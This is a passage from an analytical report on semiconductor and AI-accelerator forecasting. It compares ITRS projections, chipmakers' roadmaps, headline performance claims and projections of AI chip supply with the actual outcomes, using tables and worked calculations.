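The update is also consistent with growth of 17% a year. JEITA attributes it to a three-year delay in gate length, and three years of growth at that rate is a factor of 1.6, which reduces 120 to 75. Kahng's figure of 220 may be a mix-up with the chip's area, which the 2009 edition gives as 220 square millimetres.

The starting value also suggests that the projection is for 32-bit numbers, since that is the precision at which Cell reached 0.2 teraflops. These are Nvidia's published figures for two chips of 2022:

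| | Precision | Teraflops | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | Teraflops per 220 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 projection | 32-bit | 120 | 220 | 689 | 120 |
| 2008 update | 32-bit | 74 | 220 | 526 | 74 |
| RTX 4090 (graphics) | 32-bit | 83 | 609 | 450 | 30 |
| H100 (AI accelerator) | 32-bit | 67 | 814 | 700 | 18 |
| H100 | 16-bit, matrix | 989 | 814 | 700 | 267 |
| H100 | 8-bit, matrix | 1,979 | 814 | 700 | 535 |

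The 2008 figure looks accurate for a whole chip, but only because Nvidia's chips are about three to four times as large as the contributors assumed. For equal area, the 2007 projection was four times the speed of the RTX 4090. The game consoles it was meant to describe fell even further short of it. The PlayStation 5, Sony's current model in 2022, performs 10.3 teraflops.

Most of the error came from transistor speed. If every gain in transistor speed had gone into the clock, the chip would have run at about 34 GHz, 13 times the clock speed of the RTX 4090. The same edition of the roadmap had just cut its clock projections for ordinary processors to allow for heat, but its model for the consumer chip still included the full 17% annual gain in transistor speed.

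Two errors in the other direction made the total error smaller. The model kept the circuit design of each engine constant and shrank its area with the square of the half-pitch. In 2022, the RTX 4090 had 2.3 times the density that the model implies, even though ITRS's *System Drivers Summary* (2013) reported that transistor density in real products had grown only 1.6-fold per generation since 2007 instead of doubling, which should have made the model too optimistic. The RTX 4090 also did 1.6 times as many operations per transistor per cycle as Cell. Dividing 13 by 2.3 and 1.6 gives 3.5, which accounts for nearly all of the fourfold error.

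The projection was much more accurate about energy efficiency. It implies 0.17 teraflops per watt, and the RTX 4090 achieves 0.18. But it also put 689 watts into 220 square millimetres, an impossible 313 watts per square centimetre. The same edition capped high-performance processors at 64 watts per square centimetre. Applying that cap gives 141 watts and about 25 teraflops, close to the 30 teraflops that the RTX 4090 achieves per 220 square millimetres. As with the 2001 clock projection, a forecaster could have found most of the error by checking one part of the roadmap against another.

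Kahng, one of the contributors, wrote in 2013 that the category might be obsolete because it dated from a time when the Cell processor was prominent in game consoles, and consoles had since moved to chips combining general-purpose and graphics processors. The projection extended to 2022, about a decade after that move.

### How architecture and precision changed the outcome

The H100 is eight times as fast as the 2007 projection at 16-bit precision and 16 times as fast at 8-bit precision. Lower precision is faster partly because the circuits are smaller. The area of a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the number of significant binary digits, which is 24 for a standard 32-bit number and 11 for a 16-bit one, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about a fifth of the area of a 32-bit one. Shorter numbers also take up less memory and need less energy to move.

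The other part comes from specialised matrix circuits, which Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017. An ordinary arithmetic unit fetches its inputs for every multiplication. A matrix circuit takes in two small blocks of numbers and multiplies every row of one by every column of the other. Multiplying two 4 × 4 blocks takes 64 multiplications but involves only 32 numbers, so the circuit fetches each number once and uses it four times.

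The H100's specifications show how much each change contributes. Its ordinary units reach 67 teraflops at 32 bits and 134 at 16 bits, so halving the precision doubles throughput. Using the matrix circuits at 16 bits raises this to 989 teraflops, 7.4 times as much, and going down to 8 bits doubles it again. The contributions aren't fully separable, because small multipliers make it practical to include so many matrix circuits.

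The next table divides each chip's peak speed by its transistor count and clock rate.

| Chip | Year | Precision | Operations per cycle per million transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 2006 | 32-bit | 0.27 |
| P100 | 2016 | 32-bit | 0.47 |
| P100 | 2016 | 16-bit | 0.94 |
| V100 | 2017 | 16-bit, matrix | 3.9 |
| H100 | 2022 | 32-bit | 0.42 |
| H100 | 2022 | 16-bit, matrix | 6.8 |
| H100 | 2022 | 8-bit, matrix | 13.5 |

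For 32-bit arithmetic, the number of operations per transistor per clock cycle less than doubled in 16 years. A forecaster in 2006 who knew the H100's transistor count and clock rate exactly, and assumed the Cell processor's operations per transistor per cycle, would have predicted 43 teraflops. That is about two-thirds of the H100's actual 32-bit speed, but the chip is 23 times as fast as predicted in 16-bit matrix arithmetic and 46 times as fast in 8-bit.

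The change was also abrupt. The V100 has almost the same transistor density as the P100, released a year earlier, but does four times as many 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle. No projection of feature size could have predicted that, and a trend fitted to earlier chips would have missed it too.

The same difference affects Kogge and Dally's own forecasts. They consider a zettaflops machine (10²¹ flops) infeasible at 64-bit precision in 2036, because the arithmetic alone would use 2 to 3 gigawatts even if each operation needed only 2 to 3 picojoules, down from about 10 today. At 8-bit precision, about 500,000 H100s reach the same number of operations per second using roughly 350 megawatts for the chips. "Zettascale computing" can therefore already be achievable for AI while it remains out of reach for weather models.

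Gains from lower precision can't continue for long. Going from 32 to 4 bits takes only three halvings, and Nvidia's B200 of 2024 already supports 4-bit arithmetic. Each lower-precision format also helps only if neural networks still work with it. Kogge and Dally see more room for gains in specialised hardware and cite a bioinformatics accelerator with a 15,000-fold gain, but that gain is for one narrow task. A forecaster who extends the growth in operations per transistor from 2016 to 2022 assumes further design changes as large as the introduction of matrix circuits.

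## Do chipmakers keep to their own roadmaps?

Chipmakers nearly always ship AI accelerators close to the announced date, which is usually less than a year after the announcement. Plans for new manufacturing processes cover a longer period and have a more mixed record, which depends heavily on the company. TSMC started its last three major processes roughly when it said it would, while Intel has been between six months and three years late. Performance is harder to judge than timing. The headline figure for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators suggests a gain over the previous generation that is eight times the gain at constant number precision.

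### Announced and actual dates

A product that a chipmaker describes as "in production" may still be months from shipping to customers. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's Rubin accelerators were in "full production", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO confirms Vera Rubin NVL72 is now in production* (2026). But ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia was still getting the first systems running in its labs at that point. The first racks sold to customers shipped in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

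The table therefore dates a process from the start of volume production and a chip from its first regular shipments. For Google's TPUs, which customers mostly rent, it uses the date of general availability.

| Company | Process or chip | Planned date (when announced) | Actual date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 10 nm | second half of 2016 (before 2015) | mid-2019 | almost 3 years |
| Intel | "7 nm", later Intel 4 | 2021 (2019) | late 2023 | about 2 years |
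| Intel | Intel 3 | second half of 2023 (2021) | mid-2024 | about 6 months |
| Intel | 20A | 2024 (2021) | cancelled | – |
| Intel | 18A | early 2025 (2021) | late 2025 | 6–9 months |
| TSMC | N5 | early 2020 (2018) | spring 2020 | at most 3 months |
| TSMC | N3 | second half of 2022 (2020) | December 2022 | none |
| TSMC | N2 | 2025 (2022) | late 2025 | none |
| Samsung | 3 nm | late 2021 (2019) | June 2022 | about 6 months |
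| Samsung | 2 nm | 2025 (2021) | late 2025 | none |
| GlobalFoundries | 7 nm | second half of 2018 (2017) | cancelled | – |
| Nvidia | H100 (Hopper) | July–September 2022 (March 2022) | October 2022 | weeks |
| Nvidia | B200 (Blackwell) | August–October 2024 (May 2024) | November 2024–January 2025 | about 3 months |
| Nvidia | B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | second half of 2025 (March 2025) | July 2025 | none |
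| Nvidia | Rubin | 2026 (June 2024) | August 2026 | none |
| Nvidia | Rubin CPX | late 2026 (September 2025) | shelved | – |
| AMD | MI300X | late 2023 (June 2023) | December 2023 | none |
| AMD | MI325X | late 2024 (June 2024) | late 2024 | none |
| AMD | MI350 series | 2025 (June 2024) | June 2025 | none |
| Google | TPU v6e (Trillium) | late 2024 (May 2024) | December 2024 | none |
| Google | TPU v7 (Ironwood) | late 2025 (April 2025) | November 2025 | none |

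Four of the eleven processes arrived on time or nearly so, five were late, and the companies cancelled two. Seven of the ten accelerators arrived on time, two were slightly late, and Nvidia shelved one. The comparison favors accelerator makers because they usually give a date only once they have working chips. The table leaves out TSMC's A16 process and AMD's MI400 series, both due in the second half of 2026.

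### Intel

The dates in *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019* (Shilov, 2018) show that Intel started production on a new process every two years from 1999 to 2011. A forecaster in 2012 would have had good reason to trust its schedule. The 14 nm process then took three years instead of two. Intel planned 10 nm for the second half of 2016, but moved it to 2017, then 2018, then 2019. According to OSnews, an earlier plan had put 10 nm mass production in 2015.

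Intel confirmed the first of these delays in July 2015 and filled the gap with a third generation of 14 nm processors (Burt, 2015, *Intel Confirms Delay in 10nm Processors to 2017*). In April 2018, Intel was already shipping a few 10 nm chips and had planned volume production for later that year, but it pushed that date back by about a year, into 2019.

The problem was yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Intel wanted 10 nm to be almost 2.7 times as dense as 14 nm, according to APH Networks' *Intel's 10nm Chips to Arrive During 2019 Holiday Season*, and it had to do so without EUV lithography. Some features needed four, five or six exposures, and each additional exposure increased the risk of ruining a chip.

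In 2018 Intel promised PCs with 10 nm processors for the end of 2019, with server processors soon after. The PCs arrived on time, but the main server processors, which are larger chips, didn't arrive until April 2021. Defects affect large chips most, and AI accelerators are among the largest made, so a forecaster who assumes accelerators will be available as soon as production starts on a new process will usually be too early.

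Intel's "7 nm" process also had problems, and in July 2020 the company admitted that its yields were a year behind plan. A year later its new chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, announced "five nodes in four years", a plan that RCR Wireless News' *Research note* calls his turnaround strategy. The five nodes were Intel 7, Intel 4 (the renamed "7 nm"), Intel 3, 20A and 18A.

Intel cancelled 20A as a production process in September 2024. In *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*, Sell, then the Intel vice president in charge of technology development, wrote that 18A was going well enough for engineers to move over early. TechSpot contrasted that account with a Reuters report suggesting that 18A was far from ready. Both were partly right, since 18A worked but didn't start ramping up at Intel's new Arizona factory until October 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's fab roadmap examined*.

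Whether Intel delivered five nodes depends on what counts as a node. Counting all five is too generous for a compute forecast, because Intel 7 was an improved 10 nm process under a new name, Intel 3 was a refinement of Intel 4, and nobody could buy a chip made on 20A. RCR Wireless News' *Checking in on the Intel five nodes in four years plan* answers "Seemingly, yes" to whether Intel delivered, and quotes Intel's view that 20A was always a bridge to 18A.

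The number of nodes is a poor guide to density gains. Intel (2026) lists a gate pitch of 50 nm for 18A-P, a refined version of 18A, which is the same as for Intel 4. The taller standard cells in 18A-P are 180 nm high, compared with 240 nm for Intel 4 and 408 nm for Intel 7. Estimated from gate pitch times cell height, density rose about 2.7 times from Intel 7 to 18A, whereas four full node steps, each doubling density, would have raised it 16 times.

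Intel has kept to its shorter-term plans better since then. It started risk production (the stage before volume production) of 18A-P in June 2026, on the schedule it had given customers a year earlier. It now plans volume production on the next process, 14A, for 2028. That plan may depend more on money than on engineering, because Intel warned in July 2025 that it might drop 14A if it couldn't win a large outside customer.

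### TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries

TSMC has the best record of the four, though it sets wide target windows and tends to deliver near the end of them. It marked the start of N3 production on 29 December 2022, two days before the end of the period it had announced. That was too late for phones released in 2022, and the first phone with an N3 chip went on sale in September 2023.

Samsung was six months late with its 3 nm process. The first chips were for cryptocurrency mining, and Samsung did not put a 3 nm processor in one of its own watches until 2024. It started 2 nm production on time, but in 2025 it delayed its 1.4 nm process, which it had scheduled five years ahead, from 2027 to 2029.

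GlobalFoundries had planned volume production of 7 nm chips for the second half of 2018 but stopped the project that August. The company said it would rather spend the money on older processes, which most of its customers used. AMD, the most important customer for 7 nm, moved those products to TSMC and released them in 2018 and 2019. Intel also cancelled 20A, and in October 2024 it released the Arrow Lake processors planned for that process with most of the silicon made by TSMC. These cancellations barely reduced the industry's total output but made the industry more dependent on TSMC.

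Small delays to a new process have rarely affected AI chips, because accelerator makers usually wait years before using one. Nvidia's H100 uses a version of N5 and shipped two and a half years after N5 production began. Rubin uses a version of N3 and shipped more than three and a half years after N3 production began. AMD now plans a shorter wait, using N2 for its MI400 series within about a year of the start of N2 production, so any trouble with a new TSMC process would affect accelerators much sooner.

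### Claimed and measured density

Intel's 10 nm process met its density target but was three years late. When TechInsights took apart an early chip in 2018, it found about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, the 2.7-fold gain Intel had promised. Samsung roughly kept to its schedule for 3 nm but missed its density target. In 2021 it said its first 3 nm process would make chips up to 35% smaller than at 5 nm, but when production started in 2022, the reduction was 16%. That cut the density gain from up to 1.54 times to 1.19 times.

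TSMC's density claims are easy to misread because the figure it advertises covers only logic circuits. Apple publishes transistor counts for its phone chips, and independent analysts have measured the chips' area, so readers can calculate how much the density of a whole chip increased.

| Process step | Apple chips compared | TSMC's logic density claim | Gain for the whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
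| N7 to N5 | A13 (2019) and A14 (2020) | 1.8× | 1.55× |
| N5 to N3 | A15 (2021) and A17 Pro (2023) | 1.7× | 1.3× |

TSMC's claims could still be true despite the gap, because on-chip memory and analogue circuits shrink much less than logic. TSMC also publishes a density figure for a mixed chip (50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analogue). For N3E, the main version of N3, that figure is 1.3 times the density of N5. This matches Apple's gain almost exactly, so the mixed figure is the better input for forecasts.

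### Accelerators: dates kept, specifications changed

Nvidia's one clear delay in recent years was Blackwell. In May 2024, CEO Jensen Huang told investors that production would ramp up in the quarter ending in October. In August, the company said it had changed a mask, one of the templates for printing the chip, to improve yield, and the ramp moved to the following quarter.

Rubin came out on time by most of its published plans. Nvidia first announced it in June 2024, for 2026. In 2025 Huang expected mass production in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time*. But it was about a year late by the roadmap Nvidia showed investors in October 2023, which put Blackwell's successor, then called X100, in 2025.

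A new chip also takes time to replace the old ones. Rubin brought in about $20 billion in revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Nvidia reported data centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter, so more than 80% of that revenue still came from other products.

AMD and Nvidia have both met a release date by shipping a chip with lower specifications than they had announced. AMD's MI325X was supposed to have 288 gigabytes of memory and shipped with 256. Nvidia cut Rubin's memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes per second and the speed of its links to other GPUs from 3.6 to 3.0, without announcing either change, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). The eight-GPU version's total bandwidth fell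 further, by 26% from 176 to 130 terabytes per second, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, but peak computing speed didn't change.

Rubin shipped with 13% less bandwidth than Nvidia specified at the January 2026 launch, but almost 50% more than Nvidia's roadmap had listed in March 2025, a year and a half before the chip shipped. The roadmap figure was 13 terabytes per second, which Nvidia raised to 22 at launch. A forecaster using the older roadmap would therefore have underestimated Rubin's bandwidth.

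The next step on Nvidia's roadmap looks less certain. Rubin Ultra is due in the second half of 2027 in a new rack called Kyber, and the next generation, Feynman, in 2028, according to VRLA Tech's *Blackwell vs Rubin*. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that problems with a large circuit board in the middle of the rack had delayed Kyber to 2028. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026) puts the delay at more than twelve months and notes that Huang had shown the rack on stage only three months before. Nvidia had also dropped a stopgap design after customers objected, according to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026).

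Nvidia denied the delay and said its roadmap was unchanged (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). Its past denials have a mixed record. When reports of a Blackwell delay appeared in August 2024, Nvidia said production was on track, then delayed the ramp by a quarter a few weeks later. In July 2026, Huang rejected reports of manufacturing problems with Rubin (Hsiao, 2026, *Jensen refutes Vera Rubin's delay*), and the racks shipped the next month. A forecaster should probably treat Kyber in 2027 as doubtful. If only the rack is late, Nvidia could still sell Rubin Ultra chips in its existing racks, so the effect on total compute would be smaller than a year's delay suggests.

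Plans also change when a company finds a better use for its capacity. Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a cheaper chip for processing long inputs, in September 2025, and shelved it within months for a different type of inference chip. In November 2026 it added a Rubin GPU for scientific computing, due by 2028, according to Lilly (2026), *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7*.

Google's perfect score is weak evidence because Google announced Trillium and Ironwood only about seven months before general availability, when it already had working chips. It also publishes almost nothing about later TPUs.

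### Typical delay by horizon

The next table adds the revised dates described above, such as Intel's 2018 date for 10 nm, to those in the main table. It leaves out cancelled products.

| Company | Delay, plans up to a year ahead | Delay, plans about two years ahead or more |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | none to 1 year | 6 months to 4 years |
| TSMC | none | none to 3 months |
| Samsung | none | none to 2 years |
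| Nvidia | none to 3 months | none to 1 year |
| AMD | none | none scored |
| Google | none | no public plans |

Each cell is based on only a few cases, and the longest delays all come from Intel's 10 nm process. For the year ahead, a forecaster can reasonably use the roadmap date for an accelerator and add up to three months. For two to four years ahead, a forecaster can reasonably assume no delay for TSMC and roughly six months to a year for the others, with a small chance of several years.

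TSMC's good record in the table may not last, because Intel's would have looked just as good in 2011. Almost every leading accelerator now depends on TSMC, so a failure like Intel's at 10 nm would delay most of the industry at once.

### How headline performance misleads

Nvidia introduced the B200 in March 2024 as a 20-petaflops chip (a petaflops is 10¹⁵ operations per second). The H100 reaches 0.99 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so the B200 looks 20 times as fast. The table removes the differences in how Nvidia calculated the two figures, one at a time.

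| What the figure counts | B200 (petaflops) | Ratio to the H100's 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse (the headline) | 20 | 20 |
| 4-bit, dense | 10 | 10 |
| 8-bit, dense | 5 | 5 |
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 16-bit, dense, per die | 1.25 | 1.3 |

"Sparse" means that the hardware skips two out of every four weights in a neural network, which are assumed to be zero. This doubles the theoretical peak speed, but developers rarely train models that way. The next two steps remove the effect of the change in precision. At the same precision, the B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100. It also has 2.6 times as many transistors, so 16-bit operations per transistor did not increase.

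The last row matters because a B200 package holds two dies (pieces of silicon) and an H100 package holds one. A forecast of packages should use a factor of 2.5, and a forecast that starts from wafers should use 1.3. Power also rose, from 700 to 1,200 watts, so 16-bit performance per watt improved by a factor of about 1.5.

Nvidia has switched between counting dies and counting packages in its rack names. In March 2025 it called its planned Rubin rack "NVL144", after its 144 dies. By January 2026 it called the same rack "NVL72", after its 72 packages. *Nvidia Rubin Architecture* (Peterson, 2026) lists 3,600 petaflops per rack, which is 72 packages at a headline speed of 50 petaflops each. Multiplying 50 by the 144 in the old name would overstate the rack's speed by a factor of two. The same mistake could cause a fourfold error for the planned Rubin Ultra rack, NVL576, which has four dies in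 each of its 144 packages.

Even "constant precision" has no single answer for Rubin. Nvidia's specifications give these dense figures, apart from the inference headline:

| Precision | B200 (petaflops) | Rubin (petaflops) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6× |
| 8-bit | 5 | 17.5 | 3.5× |
| 4-bit, training | 10 | 35 | 3.5× |
| 4-bit, inference headline | 10 | 50 | 5× |

Nexithon Technologies describes the 50 petaflops as a sparse figure. The 16-bit gain again equals the growth in transistor count, from 208 billion to 336 billion. Nvidia used the design improvements to speed up lower-precision arithmetic, so the right row depends on which precision AI developers will use.

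The choice of number format greatly affects an extrapolated trend. From the H100 in October 2022 to Rubin in August 2026, speed per package grew by 44% a year at 16 bits and 77% a year at 8 bits. Comparing the H100's 16-bit speed with Rubin's headline speed gives 178% a year. Over five years, performance would grow 6-fold at the 44% rate and about 170-fold at the 178% rate.

Marketing for whole systems stretches this further. Wccftech repeats a claim that Vera Rubin achieved 40 million times more compute in ten years. At 16-bit precision, a Rubin GPU is about 190 times as fast as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. The rest must come from larger systems, lower precision and other changes in what the comparison counts.

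Nvidia also now quotes Rubin's speed for an entire 100-megawatt site, at 2 zettaflops for inference and 1.4 for training, according to ServeTheHome (2026). At 50 petaflops per GPU, the inference figure implies 40,000 GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the rest of the site's power. ServeTheHome says Raja Koduri, who described Intel's zettascale ambitions in 2021, was "not far off". At 64-bit precision, however, those 40,000 GPUs would reach only about 1.3 exaflops.

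All of these are peak speeds. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in 2024, it achieved 38–43% of the 16-bit peak, mainly because the chips spent time waiting for data and communicating with each other. A forecast of usable operations has to include the share of peak achieved, though this share doesn't affect growth rates if it stays constant. It may not stay constant for Rubin, whose 8-bit speed is 3.5 times its predecessor's while its memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times as high, at 19.2 terabytes per second compared with 8.

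Vendors sometimes advertise larger gains on real tasks than in peak speed. Nvidia cites a test by the cloud company CoreWeave in which Rubin racks ran the DeepSeek-R1 model with ten times the throughput per megawatt of the first Blackwell racks. Arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth improved much less, so some of the gain must come from software, networking or test conditions that suit the newer system.

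Some of the gain can also come from design details that peak figures leave out. Many recent models consist of separate "expert" networks, and SemiAnalysis explains that Blackwell had to rewrite a record in memory and wait each time it switched between experts. Rubin passes the new address with the instruction. This is a real improvement, but a forecaster shouldn't apply a tenfold gain on one inference task to training.

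Nvidia's training claim is closer to the specifications. According to Mujtaba, the company said at launch that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train models of this type. That fourfold reduction is only slightly larger than the 3.5-fold gain in dense 4-bit and 8-bit speed.

### AMD's efficiency targets

AMD has twice set a public target for energy efficiency several years ahead, and it beat both.

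| Target | Period | Required gain | AMD's stated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop processors | 2014–2020 | 25× | 31.7× |
| Servers with accelerators | 2020–2025 | 30× | 38× |

These results are impressive for five- and six-year horizons, over which process plans often fail. But AMD chose both the metrics and the starting points.

The laptop metric divided performance on two standard benchmarks by "typical" energy use, which assumes that a laptop spends most of its time idle or asleep. AMD's 2020 processor was about five times as fast as its 2014 one and used about a sixth of the energy, a combined improvement of roughly 30×. Most of the energy saving came from drawing less power when the processor was idle or lightly loaded. The 2014 chip is rated at 35 watts and the 2020 chip at 45, so efficiency under full load improved only about fourfold. A forecaster who took the 25× target as growth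 in operations per joule would have been far too optimistic.

The second target is more relevant to AI. It covers matrix multiplication speed per unit of power on a server with one processor and four accelerators. AMD measured scientific computing at 64-bit precision and AI training at lower precision, such as 16-bit. It then combined the two, weighting each by the energy that type of server was expected to use worldwide in 2025.

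This target was easier than it sounds because AMD's 2020 baseline used the MI50, a 2018 accelerator without matrix circuits. The MI100, released in November 2020, had them and reached seven times the MI50's peak 16-bit speed at the same 300 watts. So when AMD announced the 30× target in September 2021, it was already selling a product that delivered a large part of the AI gain. Adding matrix circuits is also a one-time gain, so forecasters shouldn't extend the target's pace of almost 100% a year beyond 2025.

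AMD's next target is a 20-fold gain in efficiency for whole racks between 2024 and 2030. That works out at 65% a year.

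## How good are projections of how many AI chips will be made?

Projections of AI chip output made up to a year ahead have mostly been within about 25% of actual output. Several made one to two and a half years ahead were too low by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5. For the next few years, these errors matter more than errors about transistor size. Sales of AI computing power rose about 2.6-fold from 2024 to 2025, although Nvidia's main chips in both years were made with the same family of TSMC processes, N5.

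### Four limits on supply

An AI accelerator in service needs four things, each with its own suppliers:

- **Advanced logic wafers** carry the dies that do the arithmetic. TSMC makes roughly 90% of them.
- **Advanced packaging** joins those dies to memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring called an interposer. TSMC's version is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".
- **High-bandwidth memory (HBM)** is stacked memory that sits beside the logic dies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it.
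- **Powered data centres** have the electricity and cooling to run the chips.

The scarcest of these sets the output, so growth in the other three adds nothing until that one expands.

### From wafers to H100-equivalents

An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, converts other chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak dense 8-bit speeds. Nvidia's B200 counts as 2.5 because its peak speed is about 5 petaflops, compared with 2 for the H100.

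The B200 has two dies of roughly 800 mm² each. A common approximation for the number of dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer = πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here S is the area of a die and d is the usable diameter, which is 294 mm for a 300 mm wafer that loses 3 mm around the edge. The second term accounts for incomplete dies at the rim. The formula gives 62 dies. Epoch AI puts die yields on advanced processes at 50–85%, with large dies towards the bottom of that range. Packaging yields are much higher, and Chen (2026) reports figures above 98% in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*.

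| For one logic wafer | Low yield | Middle | High yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Share that work | 50% | 65% | 85% |
| Finished B200s | 15 | 20 | 26 |
| H100-equivalents | 38 | 49 | 65 |

Die yield alone changes the answer by a factor of 1.7, and neither Nvidia nor TSMC publishes it.

Converting packaging capacity into chips requires a separate calculation, because interposers are made on separate wafers. A B200's two dies and eight 11 by 11 mm memory stacks cover a rectangle of about 55 by 52 mm, and about 16 of these fit on a wafer. About 30 of the smaller H100 packages fit. A CoWoS wafer therefore yields about 39 H100-equivalents if used for B200s and 29 if used for H100s. Assuming 30 packages per wafer for both chips would overestimate B200 output almost twofold.

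The next table applies these ratios to the last quarter of 2025, on the assumption that the entire supply of each input went into Nvidia's B300. The B300 has the same 8-bit speed as the B200 but 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 192. The supply figures come from Epoch, and the memory row is based on an assumed $15 per gigabyte.

| Input | Supply in the quarter | Enough for (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
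| TSMC's 5 nm-class wafers | 576,000 wafers | 28 million |
| CoWoS | about 200,000 wafers | 8 million |
| HBM | $11.2 billion | 6 million |

Actual sales were about 4.5 million, according to the company totals in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Part of each input went into less powerful chips, unsold stock or other products. A forecast based on the supply of logic wafers alone could have been six times too high.

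Power is another limit. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its accelerators, so each B200 needs about 2.4 kilowatts. If all 200,000 CoWoS wafers had gone into B200s, the quarter's output would have needed about 7.5 gigawatts. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that he was shorter of powered buildings to plug chips into than of chips. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were running. That gap comes from an assumed one-quarter delay between sale and use, so it is a plausible scenario, not a measurement.

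### How Epoch estimates sales

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from other disclosures. For Nvidia, it divides quarterly revenue from AI computing products among chip models using management's comments, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. The upper end of Epoch's 90% intervals is mostly about twice the lower end.

One useful check on Epoch's model comes from Jensen Huang, who said Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. In H100-equivalents, its total is about 7% below Huang's, because the Hopper overestimate partly offsets the Blackwell underestimate.

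The estimates for Amazon are much weaker. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon received 2 million of its Trainium2 chips during 2025. Epoch's later work on chip components uses quarterly figures that add up to 1.1 million. A projection that looked badly wrong in January might have looked right a few months later.

Estimates of the growth rate have also fallen. Epoch's January fit showed the computing power sold each quarter growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The database, last updated on 24 November 2026 according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, now shows growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or a doubling every nine months. The longer trend was higher because it included roughly sixfold growth in 2023, when the H100 arrived. After two years, a projection using 3.3 would put quarterly sales of computing power 1.7 times as high as one using 2.5.

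TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so even the "outcomes" there are analysts' estimates. Epoch uses these ranges:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |

Epoch's 2025 range draws partly on TrendForce, a market research firm whose news service had passed on industry estimates of 75,000 wafers a month for that year. Checking that projection against the range would therefore not be a fully independent test. The range does have some independent support, because Epoch calculates from chip sales that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 87% of the estimated capacity in 2025. True capacity was therefore probably not much lower than the estimate.

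### Projections from 2023 to 2025

The companies that made these projections all had a financial stake in them. TSMC pays for any factory space its customers don't fill. Nvidia and AMD give guidance to investors, who react badly if results fall short. Micron sells HBM and benefits when investors expect a large market. The only projection here that didn't come from a chip company is from the Financial Times, which in August 2023 cited people close to Nvidia on the company's production plans.

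| Made by | Date | Projection | Outcome | Outcome ÷ projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | July 2023 | AI processor revenue up 50% a year (about $9 billion in 2025) | about $22 billion | 2.3 |
| Financial Times | August 2023 | 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024 | 2.7 million, including H200s | 1.3–1.8 |
| AMD | October 2023 | over $2 billion of accelerator sales in 2024 | over $5 billion | about 2.5 |
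| TSMC | May 2024 | CoWoS capacity up 60% a year (about 37,000 wafers a month by end-2025) | 65,000–75,000 | about 1.9 |
| Micron | September 2024 | HBM market over $25 billion in 2025 | about $35 billion | up to 1.4 |
| TSMC | October 2024 | CoWoS capacity doubles in 2025 (about 75,000) | 65,000–75,000 | about 0.9 |
| Micron | December 2024 | HBM market over $30 billion in 2025 | about $35 billion | up to 1.2 |
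| TSMC | January 2025 | AI accelerator revenue doubles in 2025 (about $27 billion) | about $22 billion | about 0.8 |
| Nvidia | ten times, May 2023 to August 2025 | total revenue for the current quarter | – | 1.02–1.23 |

TSMC's guidance on CoWoS packaging capacity changed quickly. In 2023 it planned to more than double capacity by the end of 2024, and capacity rose about 2.6-fold during 2024 alone. In May 2024 it announced growth of 60% a year through 2026 (Shilov, *TSMC to Expand CoWoS Capacity by 60% Yearly Through 2026*, 2024). In October it said capacity would double in both 2024 and 2025 and still fall short of demand (TrendForce, *TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient*, 2024). The October figure was nearly right for 2025, while the May figure was too low by almost half.

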